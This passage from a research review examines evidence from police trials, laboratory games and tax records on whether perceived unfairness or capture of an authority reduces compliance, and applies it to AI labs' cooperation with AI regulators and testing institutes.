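The first randomised field trial ran from December 2009 to June 2010 in Queensland, Australia, where police stop drivers at random for breath tests. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 of these roadside operations, half to the usual routine and half to a new script. The usual stop lasted about 20 seconds and contained little beyond instructions for blowing into the device, according to a summary of *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues). Under the script, officers told drivers that the stop was random, explained its purpose, asked for their ideas about police priorities and thanked them.

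Officers gave out about 21,000 questionnaires, 300 at each scripted operation and 400 at each ordinary one. Drivers who had heard the script were 1.24 times as likely as the others to report that their views on drink-driving had changed. Their satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their reported compliance was 0.07 standard deviations higher. If answers follow a normal curve, the typical driver in the scripted group was more satisfied than about 57% of the other group and reported more compliance than about 53%.

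The Queensland trial provides little evidence about voluntary compliance. The small effect it found was on how drivers recalled behaving during the stop, when an officer was present, and the trial did not measure whether they later drove drunk. Few drivers returned the questionnaire, and those who did may have been unusually well disposed toward the police, although the two groups responded at similar rates.

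MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, repeated the experiment in Scotland and did not find the same benefits. General trust in the police and police legitimacy did not improve, and drivers' satisfaction with their treatment fell relative to the comparison group. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, attributes the result to implementation failure. If officers did not treat drivers more fairly, the trial could not test the effects of fairer treatment. It still tested whether instructing officers to be fair makes people feel fairly treated, which an overseer would want to know.

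Pósch reanalysed the Scottish data and found that drivers who felt fairly treated, for whatever reason, saw the police as more legitimate. But the trial had randomised the instruction to officers, not the drivers' feelings, so this analysis needs assumptions that the original comparison did not.

Pósch's online experiments in Britain and the United States tested the theory more directly and mostly supported it. They also separated the effects of two parts of legitimacy. A sense of duty to obey affected compliance with the law, while a sense that the police share one's values affected willingness to help them. If AI developers resemble the participants, perceived capture might reduce voluntary help before it reduces compliance with rules. A lab that thought its evaluator served a rival could keep filing every mandatory report but stop mentioning odd results that its engineers noticed.

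### Three cities and 120 streets

The most thorough police trial measured conduct, public opinion and crime. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) chose 40 high-crime residential streets in each of the US cities of Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned half of the 120 streets to officers with 40 hours of training in procedural justice, and the other half to officers with a half-day briefing on patrolling high-crime streets. Only 28 officers took part, and they patrolled for nine months. The researchers had matched them in pairs and randomly chosen one officer from each pair for the longer course.

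Observers rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions with the public, without knowing which training an officer had received. Researchers also went door to door before and after the patrols, aiming for seven interviews per street.

| Outcome | Trained officers compared with the others | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fair conduct, as observers scored it | 0.39 standard deviations higher | Yes |
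| Disrespect, as observers scored it | 0.51 lower | Yes |
| Arrests | More than 60% fewer | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police harass people on their street | 0.47 lower | Yes |
| Residents' belief that police there use too much force | 0.34 lower | Borderline |
| Recorded crime during the patrols | 14% lower | Yes |
| Residents' rating of police fairness | 0.10 higher | No |
| Legitimacy of police on the street | 0.11 lower | No |
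| Legitimacy of police across the city | 0.11 higher | No |

The result on force is borderline because Weisburd and colleagues tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. Testing for an effect in either direction would put the result just outside the usual 5% threshold.

Officers' behaviour improved and people noticed less harassment, but their view of police legitimacy did not change. Weisburd and colleagues acknowledge that this does not support Tyler's account, in which fair treatment works by raising legitimacy. Crime still fell while the patrols lasted. Part of that drop could be an artefact, because an arrest usually generates a crime record and the trained officers made fewer arrests. But the drop was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group arrested many people. In the six months after the patrols, the overall drop was smaller and no longer distinguishable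 from chance. Calls from the public showed no clear change during either period.

The missing effect on legitimacy is not a clear refutation. The project's officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time on their streets, and untrained colleagues answered many of the emergency calls. Because of the pandemic, researchers conducted the final Houston survey by telephone and completed 109 interviews, down from 277. The design could reliably detect effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so it could have missed a real effect half that size.

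In vignette experiments, by contrast, perceived legitimacy changes easily. In *'I can see that it's bad for them'*, an experiment with about 300 people, those who saw the police behave fairly rated them roughly half a standard deviation more legitimate than those who saw unfair conduct. Nagin and Telep's objection would lead one to expect this contrast, since participants judge an officer only on the facts in the study, while residents of a high-crime street have years of other information about the police.

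Among the parts of fair conduct, training raised voice by 0.39 standard deviations, respect by 0.27 and neutrality by 0.22. Its effect on trustworthy motives was 0.16, too small to distinguish from chance. An organisation can teach its staff to listen more easily than it can make them look disinterested. This matters because a developer who suspects capture doubts the overseer's motives, which training changed least.

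### Nursing homes, cartels and moonshine

Unlike a driver who meets one officer at a roadblock for a few seconds, an AI lab deals with the same evaluators repeatedly, knows the rules in detail and can appeal to their superiors. Regulated businesses are a closer comparison, but nobody has run trials on them comparable to those on the police.

In the late 1980s, Australia's federal government introduced a common set of care standards for nursing homes and sent teams to inspect homes against them. The criminologists Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite interviewed managers after one inspection and compared the managers' opinions with the ratings their homes received at a later one, so they didn't have to rely on managers' own accounts of whether their homes complied.

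They also studied whether inspectors who had worked in the industry were softer on it. In work published in 1992, they concluded that capture consisted of several distinct attitudes. Inspectors might identify with the industry, sympathise with the difficulties of a particular home or shrink from tough enforcement, but those who showed one of these attitudes did not reliably show the others. A career in the industry explained little of the difference between inspectors. Outsiders who see an AI institute as captured because it hires from the labs might therefore be relying on a poor predictor of its conduct.

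Makkai and Braithwaite found that some aspects of procedural justice were associated with better compliance later and others were not. The manner of enforcement seemed to matter more clearly. Homes tended to improve after visits from inspection teams that voiced firm disapproval while treating managers with respect. They did worse after visits from teams that either humiliated managers or excused them. However, the government had not assigned inspectors at random, so teams and homes may have differed in ways that the analysis missed.

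*Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* (Murphy, Bradford and Jackson, 2016) surveyed tax offenders and found that fair treatment was linked to compliance through both legitimacy and social identity, with identity mattering slightly more. Offenders who saw a greater risk of punishment complied slightly less. This might be because threats provoke defiance, or because people who are still cheating have good reason to expect a penalty. The finding on identity fits poorly with Pósch's experiments, where fair treatment worked by giving people a sense of power rather than a sense of belonging. A large AI company already has plenty of power, so giving it a sense of power may have little effect.

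Interviews can show how firms respond collectively, which surveys of individuals miss. The legal scholar Christine Parker interviewed people on both sides of the Australian competition regulator's action against cartels, whose members had secretly fixed prices. Parker began with a problem called the deterrence trap. Cartels are hard to detect, so a fine large enough to deter them might be more than a firm could pay. One solution is to persuade businesses that price-fixing is wrong, so that they police themselves.

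In 2006 Parker identified a second trap and named it the compliance trap. Many business people did not regard price-fixing as morally serious. When the regulator treated it as a disgrace, they felt unfairly stigmatised and complained to politicians, who had never firmly backed the moral judgement in the law. A regulator in that position can keep condemning the offence and risk losing political support, or it can treat the offence as a technical matter and give up the moral commitment it needed.

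This is the closest thing in the business literature to a legitimacy spiral, and it works through politics. The firms could weaken the regulator by lobbying to have it restrained, without breaking more rules. AI companies can do the same. They also face a weak version of the deterrence trap, since California's maximum fine under SB 53 is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model early. However, interviews cannot show how often the compliance trap occurs, and people who have just paid a fine are not neutral about whether it was fair.

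In the late nineteenth century, American federal agents tried to collect liquor tax from moonshiners, who distilled spirits illegally. Neighbours warned the distillers that agents were coming, and few would inform on them or convict them. Drawing on the historian Wilbur Miller, Thacher describes how the Bureau of Internal Revenue won cooperation by limiting its enforcement. It pursued people who knew they were breaking the law, offered clemency to many others and seized less property.

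An AI regulator could likewise drop duties that even careful developers consider pointless. This could make it more legitimate to the firms it regulates but less legitimate to everyone else, because users and campaigners might take the visibly lighter requirements as proof of capture.

### Obedience an authority has not earned

Thacher objects that even if fair treatment does make people comply, it would do so whether or not they ought to. Garry McCarthy, who ran the Chicago police from 2011, summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". He wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain each stop, which he called "selling" it. Recorded street stops roughly tripled in two years. A later analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union suggested that in nearly half of them, officers had not recorded the reasonable suspicion that the law requires.

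A theory from the psychologist Allan Lind explains why selling might work. People care whether an outcome is fair but often can't tell, so they use how the decision was made as a clue. Someone stopped in the street doesn't know what the officer knew, and assumes that a respectful officer had a good reason. An authority that understands this can treat people respectfully without having a good reason for its decision. Some of the research counts a hearing as fair even when the official's interest in people's views "is not going to change anything".

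Tyler's defenders reply that genuine procedural justice includes weighing the facts carefully and setting bias aside, so a polite but sham process would not qualify. Thacher accepts that they mean more than politeness, but argues that even a careful, unbiased procedure leaves open whether the authority should be intervening at all. The public may also recognize a sham process and come to treat comment cards and stock explanations as cover for decisions already made.

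Applied to AI, the objection is that a captured overseer could keep trust it doesn't deserve. It could hold consultations, publish its reasoning and thank every participant while exempting a favoured company from the most important tests. Lind's theory predicts that this would persuade users more than rival labs. Users know almost nothing about how a model performed in testing, so they would have to judge the overseer by how it treats people, whereas a rival lab that had taken the same tests could compare the results.

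### Firms with lawyers and large stakes

Nearly all of this research concerns individuals making low-stakes decisions. A breath test takes a driver less than a minute, whereas a failed safety evaluation might delay a product on which a company has spent billions. Tyler notes in his own book that revolutionaries tend to campaign about unfair distribution and seldom about procedure. Hamilton suggested that fair procedures give an authority more time only up to a point, because citizens who are short of potatoes may not be content with the freedom to complain about the shortage. A company facing a ruinous finding may likewise care little that the evaluator gave it a fair hearing.

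Companies also divide the decision among several people. In an AI lab, an engineer might notice that a model behaves dangerously, a lawyer decides whether the event meets the legal definition of an incident, and an executive decides whether to release the model anyway. The police research is most relevant to the engineer, who often acts alone and unchecked, with little personal consequence, and least relevant to the executive, who has advisers to estimate the penalty and shareholders who bear part of it. The lawyer may have contempt for the overseer and still recommend full disclosure, because being caught in a false statement to the government would be worse than disclosing the incident.

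The police trials are also limited because they tried to raise fairness above its usual level, while a spiral begins when fairness falls. Weisburd and colleagues' figures give slight evidence about falls. Over half of the difference in perceived harassment arose because residents on streets with ordinary patrols came to perceive more of it, and the rest because residents perceived less where officers had the longer training. Yet legitimacy did not measurably drop on the streets with ordinary patrols.

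An institute that tests AI models could randomise which product teams within each company get to answer draft findings or receive a full account of how the institute handles conflicts of interest. Researchers would learn little from trying to randomise a national AI regulator's reputation across half a dozen companies.

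## Laboratory experiments with biased or bought authorities

In a laboratory, researchers can invent an authority, corrupt it for some participants but not for others, and compare how many people in each group follow its rules. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so a general dislike of authority cannot explain the difference, as it could in the surveys. The setting is less realistic, though, because most of these experiments are short games for small sums of money.

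### Rules from a corrupted vote

*Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance* (Apffelstaedt and Freundt, 2024) reports the closest test of the hypothesis, though it involved no inspectors or penalties. Each online session had 100 participants and a lottery with one prize of £100. Fifty participants would receive ten tickets each and the rest would receive none. Before learning which group they were in, all participants decided whether they would give three tickets to someone who had none if they received tickets themselves. Three of the 500 tickets were worth 60 pence on average.

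Participants first made this choice without any rule. They then voted on whether a code of conduct for a second round would ask everyone to give or not to give. Nobody would gain or lose money for breaking the code, so any compliance was voluntary.

In the baseline session, a simple majority decided. In the other three, participants learned after voting that the vote would not be fair. In one session, votes counted only if the voter paid 20 pence. In another, voters could earn 20 pence by switching to the opposite rule. In the last of the three, only the votes of people with household incomes above £40,000 counted. Everyone then chose what to do under each possible rule, before learning which had won. The researchers later ran a fifth session in which a coin flip chose the rule.

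| How the rule came about | Gave when the rule said to give | Kept their tickets when the rule said to keep them |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 61% | 39% |
| Fair vote | 85% | 70% |
| Corrupted vote, average of three kinds | about 74% | about 69% |
| Coin flip | 75% | 70% |

A fair vote for giving cut the share of people who gave nothing from 39% to 15%. Corruption removed nearly half of this effect. The three kinds of interference lowered compliance by similar amounts, between 9 and 12 percentage points, and most of the drop came from people who had not given in the first round. About two-thirds of them followed the giving rule after a fair vote, compared with about four in ten after a corrupted one. Compliance with the rule against giving barely changed.

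After a corrupted vote, the giving rule still increased giving, but only about as much as a rule imposed by a coin flip. Some participants apparently gave because there was a rule, regardless of how it was chosen. By analogy, an overseer that looks captured might lose the extra cooperation that legitimacy brings but keep the cooperation people would give under any rule.

Participants also reacted to bias they only imagined. The interference shifted the vote by 3 to 11 percentage points and never changed the winner, but nobody told them this. In the session with bribes, 70% of participants gave answers implying that they expected a shift of more than ten points. Apffelstaedt and Freundt found that each extra ten points of expected bias was associated with about three points less compliance, and that compliance was about ten points lower among people whose own vote did not count. These two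 factors explained roughly 80% of the difference between the fair and corrupted sessions. This comes close to measuring the effect of perceived capture, but the experiment did not randomly assign beliefs. In two of the sessions, people also lost their vote through their own choice to refuse to pay or to take the money.

### Why only the costly rule suffered

Most safety rules resemble the rule to give, because they ask a developer to sacrifice something, such as an earlier release, largely for other people's benefit. The rule against giving required no sacrifice. If this difference explains the different results, distrust of an overseer would most reduce compliance with the rules that most need legitimacy, while labs would keep following rules that suit them, such as a duty to protect their models from theft. An overseer that averaged compliance across all its rules could miss the drop.

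Apffelstaedt and Freundt suggest another explanation. After the first round, they had shown each participant the choices of five earlier players, randomly assigning a sample with either four givers or two. Those who saw fewer givers were more likely to obey the rule against giving, but the sample made no clear difference to obedience to the rule to give. People seem to have kept their tickets partly because they expected others to, and the corrupted vote left that expectation unchanged. *Why people follow rules* sets out a framework for such experiments that separates four motives: respect for rules, incentives, expectations about other people, and concern for how one's behaviour affects them. In those terms, a corrupted procedure weakens respect for a rule but need not change what people expect of each other.

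The two explanations differ on what would happen to a costly rule that labs follow mainly because their rivals do. If cost is decisive, perceived capture would directly weaken compliance with the rule. If motive is decisive, it would weaken compliance only once labs expected their rivals to stop complying. The experiment tested only one rule of each kind, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

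Other experiments have also found that people cooperate more under arrangements they have chosen. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) studied a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. Some groups voted to change the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice if the other player cooperated too, while a computer randomly imposed the same change on other groups. Apffelstaedt and Freundt report that cooperation was about 14 percentage points higher when players had chosen the change. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) studied 1,541 Ugandan farmers from 50 communities and found that they contributed more to a common fund under leaders they had elected than under leaders picked by lottery.

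AI companies don't elect their regulators, but they can help write the rules. These experiments suggest that taking part would make a company more willing to comply. It could also make smaller developers and users less willing, because a rule that the largest labs helped draft looks like capture to anyone left out.

### Enforcers who profit

An overseer also enforces rules, and its financial interests may affect how people see it. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, studied this with a public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone. One player acted as the authority and could choose another to punish after seeing the contributions. The remaining players could then help or hinder the authority, and their choice served as a measure of its legitimacy.

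Players were more willing to help an authority on a fixed salary than one that personally profited from the penalties when they could see the authority's decisions clearly. This held even after Dickson and colleagues accounted for what the players stood to gain. Making the decisions harder to see reduced support for salaried authorities but not for those that profited.

This finding complicates game models in which regulators are paid for every unsafe developer they catch, because the bounty may give bystanders, such as engineers who could report a problem, a reason to doubt the regulators' motives. The finding also suggests that an honest overseer loses support by being secretive. The American government may have missed out on support for its testers by withholding the metrics in its 2026 testing framework. The experiment did not cover auditors paid by the company they audit, whose incentive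 is instead to overlook problems.

Michael Muthukrishna, a behavioural scientist, and three colleagues ran an experiment in which the enforcer could take bribes. *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) describes the experiment, which the team first published in 2017. The 274 participants, all in Canada, played a public goods game in groups of four to seven, with a leader who could punish players who contributed little. In one version, players could also offer the leader money, which the instructions never called a bribe. The leader could take the money, punish the player or do nothing.

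Contributions to the pot fell by 25% when bribery was possible. More powerful leaders had about twice the odds of accepting a bribe. Strong leaders had increased contributions where the pot gave low returns, but when they could take bribes they used their power to enrich themselves.

The 25% drop in contributions does not measure the effect of distrust. Bribes gave players another use for their money and another way to avoid punishment, so they could have contributed less even if nobody thought less of the leader. Each round also had a newly drawn leader, which kept leaders from building a good or bad reputation.

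The team then tried to reduce corruption through transparency. Partial transparency revealed only how much the leader put into the pot, while full transparency revealed all the leader's decisions, including the bribes. Full transparency worked best where leaders were strong and the pot paid poorly, raising contributions by 0.47 standard deviations, almost to the level without bribery. It also helped wherever the pot paid well. But where leaders were weak and the pot paid poorly, full transparency had no effect and partial transparency lowered contributions by a further 0.10 standard deviations. Muthukrishna thinks disclosure backfired because it showed players that hardly anyone was contributing, which made contributing look foolish.

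Government AI testers who depend on agreements with labs are weak leaders in this sense. If they published figures showing that most labs gave them little time with new models, a more generous lab might give less. Publishing how the testers reach their own decisions carries less of this risk, and the results of Dickson and colleagues suggest that it would win them support. Muthukrishna and colleagues urge great caution in applying the bribery results outside the laboratory.

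They also found that players' odds of taking a bribe were about 1.2 times as high for each additional standard deviation of corruption in the countries where they had lived. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people carry habits learned under one authority into their dealings with the next. If so, developers who learned to evade an AI regulator might keep doing so after it is reformed.

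### Disagreement with what the authority punishes

People can also reject an authority because they dislike its decisions, whether or not it is corrupt. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, Alam and Rai (2025) asked 528 people to read about police who gave a peaceful protester a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service. Half read that the man was protesting against government corruption, and half that he was protesting against laws banning animal cruelty.

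Readers who read about the anti-corruption protester rated the legitimacy of the police at 3.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.50 in the other group. They also said they would be less willing to obey the police, with an average rating of 4.78 compared with 5.49. In a second experiment, this lower willingness to obey extended to an unrelated rule about a park's closing time. A third experiment also varied the police's reputation for fair procedure, and only agreement with the punished act predicted willingness to obey.

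For AI, the result suggests that developers who believe in releasing models openly would think less of a regulator that fined someone for doing so, even if the hearing was fair, and might then resist its other rules too. This would look like the effect of perceived capture, but proving that the regulator was independent would not fix it.

The protest story does not isolate moral agreement. Police who punish someone for criticising government corruption may seem to be protecting corrupt officials, so readers could also have inferred that the police were captured. That inference is less likely to be the whole explanation because the same pattern appeared in a fifth experiment about a minor offence.

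People may also use an authority's character to work out what a rule is for. In *Perceived legitimacy of authority influences rule endorsement and intent to comply*, Radkani, Qian and Saxe showed online participants 50 realistic rules, ranging from very good to very bad. Participants endorsed the same rule more, and were more willing to follow it, when they believed that an impartial, competent and benevolent authority had set it. If labs reason similarly, they will see a vague testing requirement from a regulator they consider captured as a favour to a rival. They would then have little reason to honour its purpose and might satisfy only its wording, although the study did not measure this kind of gaming.

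### Trust and power in imaginary tax systems

The slippery slope framework predicts that trust and power each raise compliance, and that trust matters most when power is low. *Trust in Authorities and Power to Enforce Tax Compliance* (Wahl, Kastlunger and Kirchler, 2010) tested the framework in two experiments set in an invented country. Participants read that the country's tax authorities were either trustworthy or not, and either good or bad at catching evaders.

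In the first experiment, 120 students received an income in each of 20 periods and decided how much of a tax of 1,400 units to pay. The actual chance of an audit was 10% for everyone, regardless of the description, and the fine equalled the amount evaded. Evading one unit of tax therefore saved one unit and cost 0.2 units on average, so evasion was profitable. In the second experiment, 127 self-employed people said how likely they would be to pay honestly and to cheat where detection was extremely unlikely, for example by claiming dinners with friends as business meals.

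| Description of the authorities | Tax paid by students, out of 1,400 | Intention to pay honestly, 1 to 7 | Intention to cheat where detection is unlikely, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy and weak | 656 | 4.16 | 4.12 |
| Untrustworthy and powerful | 796 | 5.02 | 4.70 |
| Trustworthy and weak | 719 | 4.96 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy and powerful | 1,043 | 5.84 | 3.58 |

Both trust and power raised people's intention to pay. Power also clearly raised the amount students actually paid, but the effect of trust narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Only students whose authority was both trustworthy and powerful paid distinctly more than the rest.

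Trust raised students' payments by 63 units under a weak authority and by 247 under a powerful one, although chance could explain the difference between these effects. Among the self-employed, trust raised the intention to pay by about 0.8 under both kinds of authority. These results do not support the prediction that trust matters most when power is low. If AI oversight works the same way, a reputation for being captured could reduce cooperation with the European Commission, which can impose fines, as much as with a testing institute that cannot.

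Power raised people's intention to cheat covertly when they distrusted the authority and lowered it when they trusted the authority. This interaction was statistically significant, though the only clear difference among the four groups was between people facing a trusted powerful authority and those facing a distrusted one. For AI, the result suggests that larger fines could improve the reports a distrusted regulator can check while making labs more inclined to hide the rest.

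Wahl and colleagues also measured why people complied, using Braithwaite's postures of commitment (for voluntary compliance) and resistance (for enforced compliance). Resistance was highest under authorities that were powerful but untrustworthy. This resistance result is weaker evidence than it looks, because one resistance question asked whether the tax office cared more about catching people than helping them. Participants had just read that the untrustworthy authorities were not service-oriented, so some may have been repeating the description.

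### When harsher enforcement builds trust

The least certain part of the spiral is whether tougher enforcement deepens distrust or reduces it. Gangl, van Dijk and colleagues (2020), in *Building versus maintaining a perceived confidence-based tax climate*, tested this by changing the authority partway through the experiment. They note that earlier work, including a 44-nation study by Batrancea and colleagues (2019), had considered how context alters the effect of enforcement on compliance, but not its effect on trust.

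In the first of two experiments, 199 people in Austria imagined running a business in a fictional country. A friend told them that taxpayers and the tax authority either trusted or mistrusted each other. After making some tax decisions, they learned that a new government had changed the authority. It now imposed either harsh or mild penalties, and its staff were either professional and law-abiding or neither.

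Across the two experiments, harsh penalties from a professional authority turned a hostile climate into a trusting one. When the climate was already trusting, harsh penalties from such an authority reduced trust, while mild ones preserved it. The rating scale could explain part of this pattern, because ratings near either end have little room to move except toward the middle. But trust held when penalties were mild, so harshness itself probably caused some of the decline.

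A law that placed government evaluators inside AI companies might therefore affect some labs differently from others. Strict and visibly professional enforcement could interrupt a spiral at labs that already considered the overseer hostile or biased, but at labs that had been cooperating willingly, it might look like an accusation and start one. The experiment cannot show how long either change would last, because participants rated the new authority only once, right after reading about it.

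### Small stakes, single players and short games

The sums in these experiments were tiny. The decision to give away lottery tickets was worth 60 pence, Wahl and colleagues paid students €3.70 on average, and most participants in the protest experiments earned 25 cents for answering hypothetical questions. People can easily afford to act on their sense of fairness when so little money is at stake. As with the roadside trials, the effects may therefore be larger than any that would appear in a company's decision about a major release.

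As in the police vignettes, participants knew the authority only from a short description. Students in Varosia rated their trust at about 5.8 out of 7 after the favourable description and 1.8 after the unfavourable one. Real accusations of capture are disputed, and the accused overseer answers them, so people's beliefs about an AI regulator would usually differ by much less.

All the participants acted as individuals, as in the police research. None of these experiments asked groups with managers and internal rules to decide together, although researchers could arrange that quite cheaply. Belief in an authority's legitimacy may matter less inside a company. Eyal and Fu (2025) call psychological belief a "very flimsy basis" for a theory of legitimacy, and note that Max Weber thought people may also submit out of self-interest or because they have no acceptable alternative.

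The games were also too short and too fixed to produce a spiral. Apffelstaedt and Freundt's sessions took about 15 minutes. Wahl and colleagues set the audits in advance, so students who stopped paying were not audited more often and had no new reason to resent the authority. An experiment could instead raise or lower each period's audit rate according to what the group had just paid, and ask players each period how much they trusted the authority. Over enough periods, it would show whether an initial loss of trust faded or grew, at least among people playing for a few euros.

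## Tax records after a loss of trust

Unlike the laboratory games, tax records cover decades and involve sums large enough for people to notice. They also show what people paid, which may differ from what they say they would pay. But nobody randomly assigned these taxpayers to distrust the state, so researchers have to rule out other explanations.

### Britain's poll tax

Until 1990, local councils in England and Wales raised part of their funding through "rates", a tax on property owners that dated from 1601 and was based on a property's rental value. Margaret Thatcher's government then replaced rates with the community charge, better known as the poll tax. This was a flat sum per adult, so a millionaire owed the same as a shop assistant in the same council area. Students and the unemployed paid a fifth of it, and a few groups, including nuns, paid nothing. The tax provoked riots, and an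 organised campaign urged people not to register or pay. John Major, Thatcher's successor, called the tax "uncollectible" in a letter, and in 1993 the government replaced it with the council tax, which again depended on property values.

Besley and colleagues used records from 346 councils between 1980 and 2009 to test their model's prediction that evasion fades slowly after a temporary shock. They measured evasion as the share of tax owed that a council failed to collect, after adjusting for arrears. This measure includes open refusal to pay as well as concealment. It probably misses people who stayed off the population registers, because councils used those registers to calculate how much poll tax they were owed.

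Before the poll tax, evasion averaged 2.8% and varied little between councils. In 1990–92 it jumped to between 10 and 15% and began to vary widely between them. In 1993–94, after the tax had gone, it was still 6.3%. Between half and 70% of the increase disappeared almost as soon as the tax did, but evasion took about ten years to return to its 1980s level.

Recovery took longest where evasion had risen most. Besley and colleagues split the councils into two halves by how much evasion had risen under the poll tax, after adjusting for the size of the bill, incomes, housing and party politics. The two halves had been alike throughout the 1980s. From 1993 to 2002, evasion was higher every year in the half with the larger rise, but the gap narrowed. Over the whole period, councils lost between £3.9 billion and £5.5 billion in 2009 prices, at least a fifth of a year's council tax. About half of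 that loss came after abolition.

The effect of the shock seems to have faded rather than reinforced itself, since evasion declined afterward. But the government abolished the poll tax after three years, so the records cannot show what would have happened if it had stayed.

### Whether councils had stopped trying

Perhaps people kept evading because some councils were bad at collecting tax or didn't want to collect it. The Labour Party, then in opposition, organised protests against the poll tax, and evasion was about four percentage points higher in councils that Labour controlled. If those councils had been lenient with non-payers at first and slowly become stricter, the records would show the same gradual recovery.

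Besley and colleagues checked this in several ways. Councils send late payers a reminder and then, if that fails, a court summons. After 1993, the number of summonses per reminder followed the same path in both halves, so the councils with more evasion were apparently not more lenient. Letting Labour councils follow their own path over time did not change the result. The same councils collected a property tax from businesses, and evasion of that tax showed no such difference between the two halves. This suggests that the councils' collection departments were not the problem, although firms have reasons to pay that households lack, such as keeping access to public contracts.

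These checks apply to the years after the poll tax. In *Norms of tax compliance*, Besley, Jensen and Persson (2015) concede that people may have refused to pay the poll tax because they expected lax enforcement, but they think this expectation is an implausible explanation for evasion of the tax that replaced it.

The study also did not measure people's beliefs. It treats the evasion left over after adjusting for known factors as a sign that people had become less willing to pay. Council totals cannot show why the effect lasted. People may have cared less about their reputation once their neighbours had stopped paying, as the model assumes. They may also have got used to not paying, or had less money for the new tax because they were still paying off poll tax debts.

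An earlier version of the study found that the same increase in enforcement also reduced evasion by less in councils with a history of high poll tax evasion. It relied on close elections, which created nearly random differences in enforcement because councils run by a single party enforced taxes more forcefully than coalitions did. If AI companies respond similarly, higher penalties will do less to reduce non-compliance when an overseer waits until it is common before imposing them.

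The public thought the poll tax was unfair, which is different from thinking that an interested party had captured the councils collecting it. Some of those councils opposed the tax. The closest AI equivalent would be a testing rule that costs a start-up as much as it costs Google. A government can repeal such a rule and keep the overseer, as Britain repealed the poll tax and kept its councils. But developers who think an overseer works for a rival will suspect its next rule too, so trust may take longer to recover than it did in Britain.

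### When the president's party changes

The closest tax evidence on an authority that seems to belong to the other side comes from the United States. Cullen, Turner and Washington (2021), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion*, studied how people report their income when the president comes from the party they usually vote against. The president heads the executive branch, which includes the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. In surveys, people who shared the president's party had more confidence in the executive branch and were less likely to say that their taxes were too high or that the government spent too much.

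Cullen and colleagues used tax records from 1,907 counties that had favoured the same party in every presidential election from 1996 to 2008. They compared 1999 with 2001, before and after George W. Bush succeeded Bill Clinton, and 2007 with 2009, before and after Barack Obama succeeded Bush. Each county's favoured party therefore held the presidency in two of the four years. To separate evasion from real changes in income, they adjusted for the wages, interest and unemployment benefits that employers, banks and government agencies had reported for each county.

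| Outcome | Change when the average county gains a president from its own party |
|---|---|
| Wages reported | No clear change |
| Financial and retirement income reported | No clear change |
| Small-business and rental income reported | 2.6% higher |
| Claims for the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low earners | 0.9% lower |
| Claims for that credit by people with self-employment income | 1.2% lower |
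| Self-employed people reporting almost exactly the lowest income that earns the full credit | 2.3% lower |
| Tax returns audited | Nearly 4% lower |

The last two rows are indirect signs of evasion. Earlier audits had shown that self-employed people whose income is exactly at the most profitable level have often made the figure up. Computers select most audits by flagging returns that look wrong, so fewer audits suggest more honest returns. Audits that ended in a demand for more tax also became less common.

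These effects are small partly because even partisan counties have voters on both sides. In the average county, the share of voters on the president's side changed by only about 30 percentage points. If a whole county switched from opposing the president to supporting him, the estimates imply it would report about 9% more small-business and rental income. For comparison, Cullen and colleagues cite research in which taxpayers reported about 15% more business income in the year after an audit.

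Fear of audits probably doesn't explain the result, because Republicans and Democrats expected audits about equally in three surveys taken under presidents of both parties. Economic conditions are harder to rule out as an explanation, because Republican counties have more self-employed people and the change of president in 2008 coincided with the start of a deep recession. Most of the results held after further adjustments for unemployment and house prices. But the two elections produced different patterns. After 2000, the effect appeared in credit claims but not in reported income or audits. After 2008, it appeared in reported income and audits, while the most suspicious credit claims moved opposite to the expected direction in two of three versions of the analysis. Cullen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of evasion may be easier or better known at different times. Some of these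 effects may also be noise.

County totals also cannot prove that the people who disliked the president were the ones who changed their returns. A voter may evade tax because they dislike what the government will buy, without thinking that tax officials favour anyone. The study is therefore more direct evidence of a link between political hostility and evasion than of one between perceived capture and evasion.

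The comparison also shows only how counties changed relative to one another. As one county gained a friendly president, another lost one, so evasion across the country need not have changed. Similarly, some developers might become less candid with an AI institute closely identified with one administration, while others became more candid. If every lab suspected the overseer of serving someone else, no gain in candour would offset the loss.

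Some states base their own income tax on the federal return, so anyone who lies to one government has to lie to both. Cullen and colleagues found that credit claims and audits in those states responded less to a change of president, though reported income did not show the same pattern. The response was generally larger in counties that opposed both the president and their state's governor. Similarly, if a lab had to send the same incident report to California and the European Commission, it could not mislead the one it distrusted without misleading the other.

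### Income that someone else reports

Reported wages did not respond to a change of president, probably because wages are hard to hide from the tax authority. The best evidence that they are hard to hide comes from a Danish experiment described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

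The auditors found almost no evasion of income that a third party, such as an employer or bank, had already reported to the authority, but substantial evasion of income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited declared more of this self-reported income the next year. The threatening letters had the same effect, which was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit. Kleven and colleagues conclude that most Danes comply mainly because they are unable to cheat, so their good record is weak evidence of how willing they are to pay.

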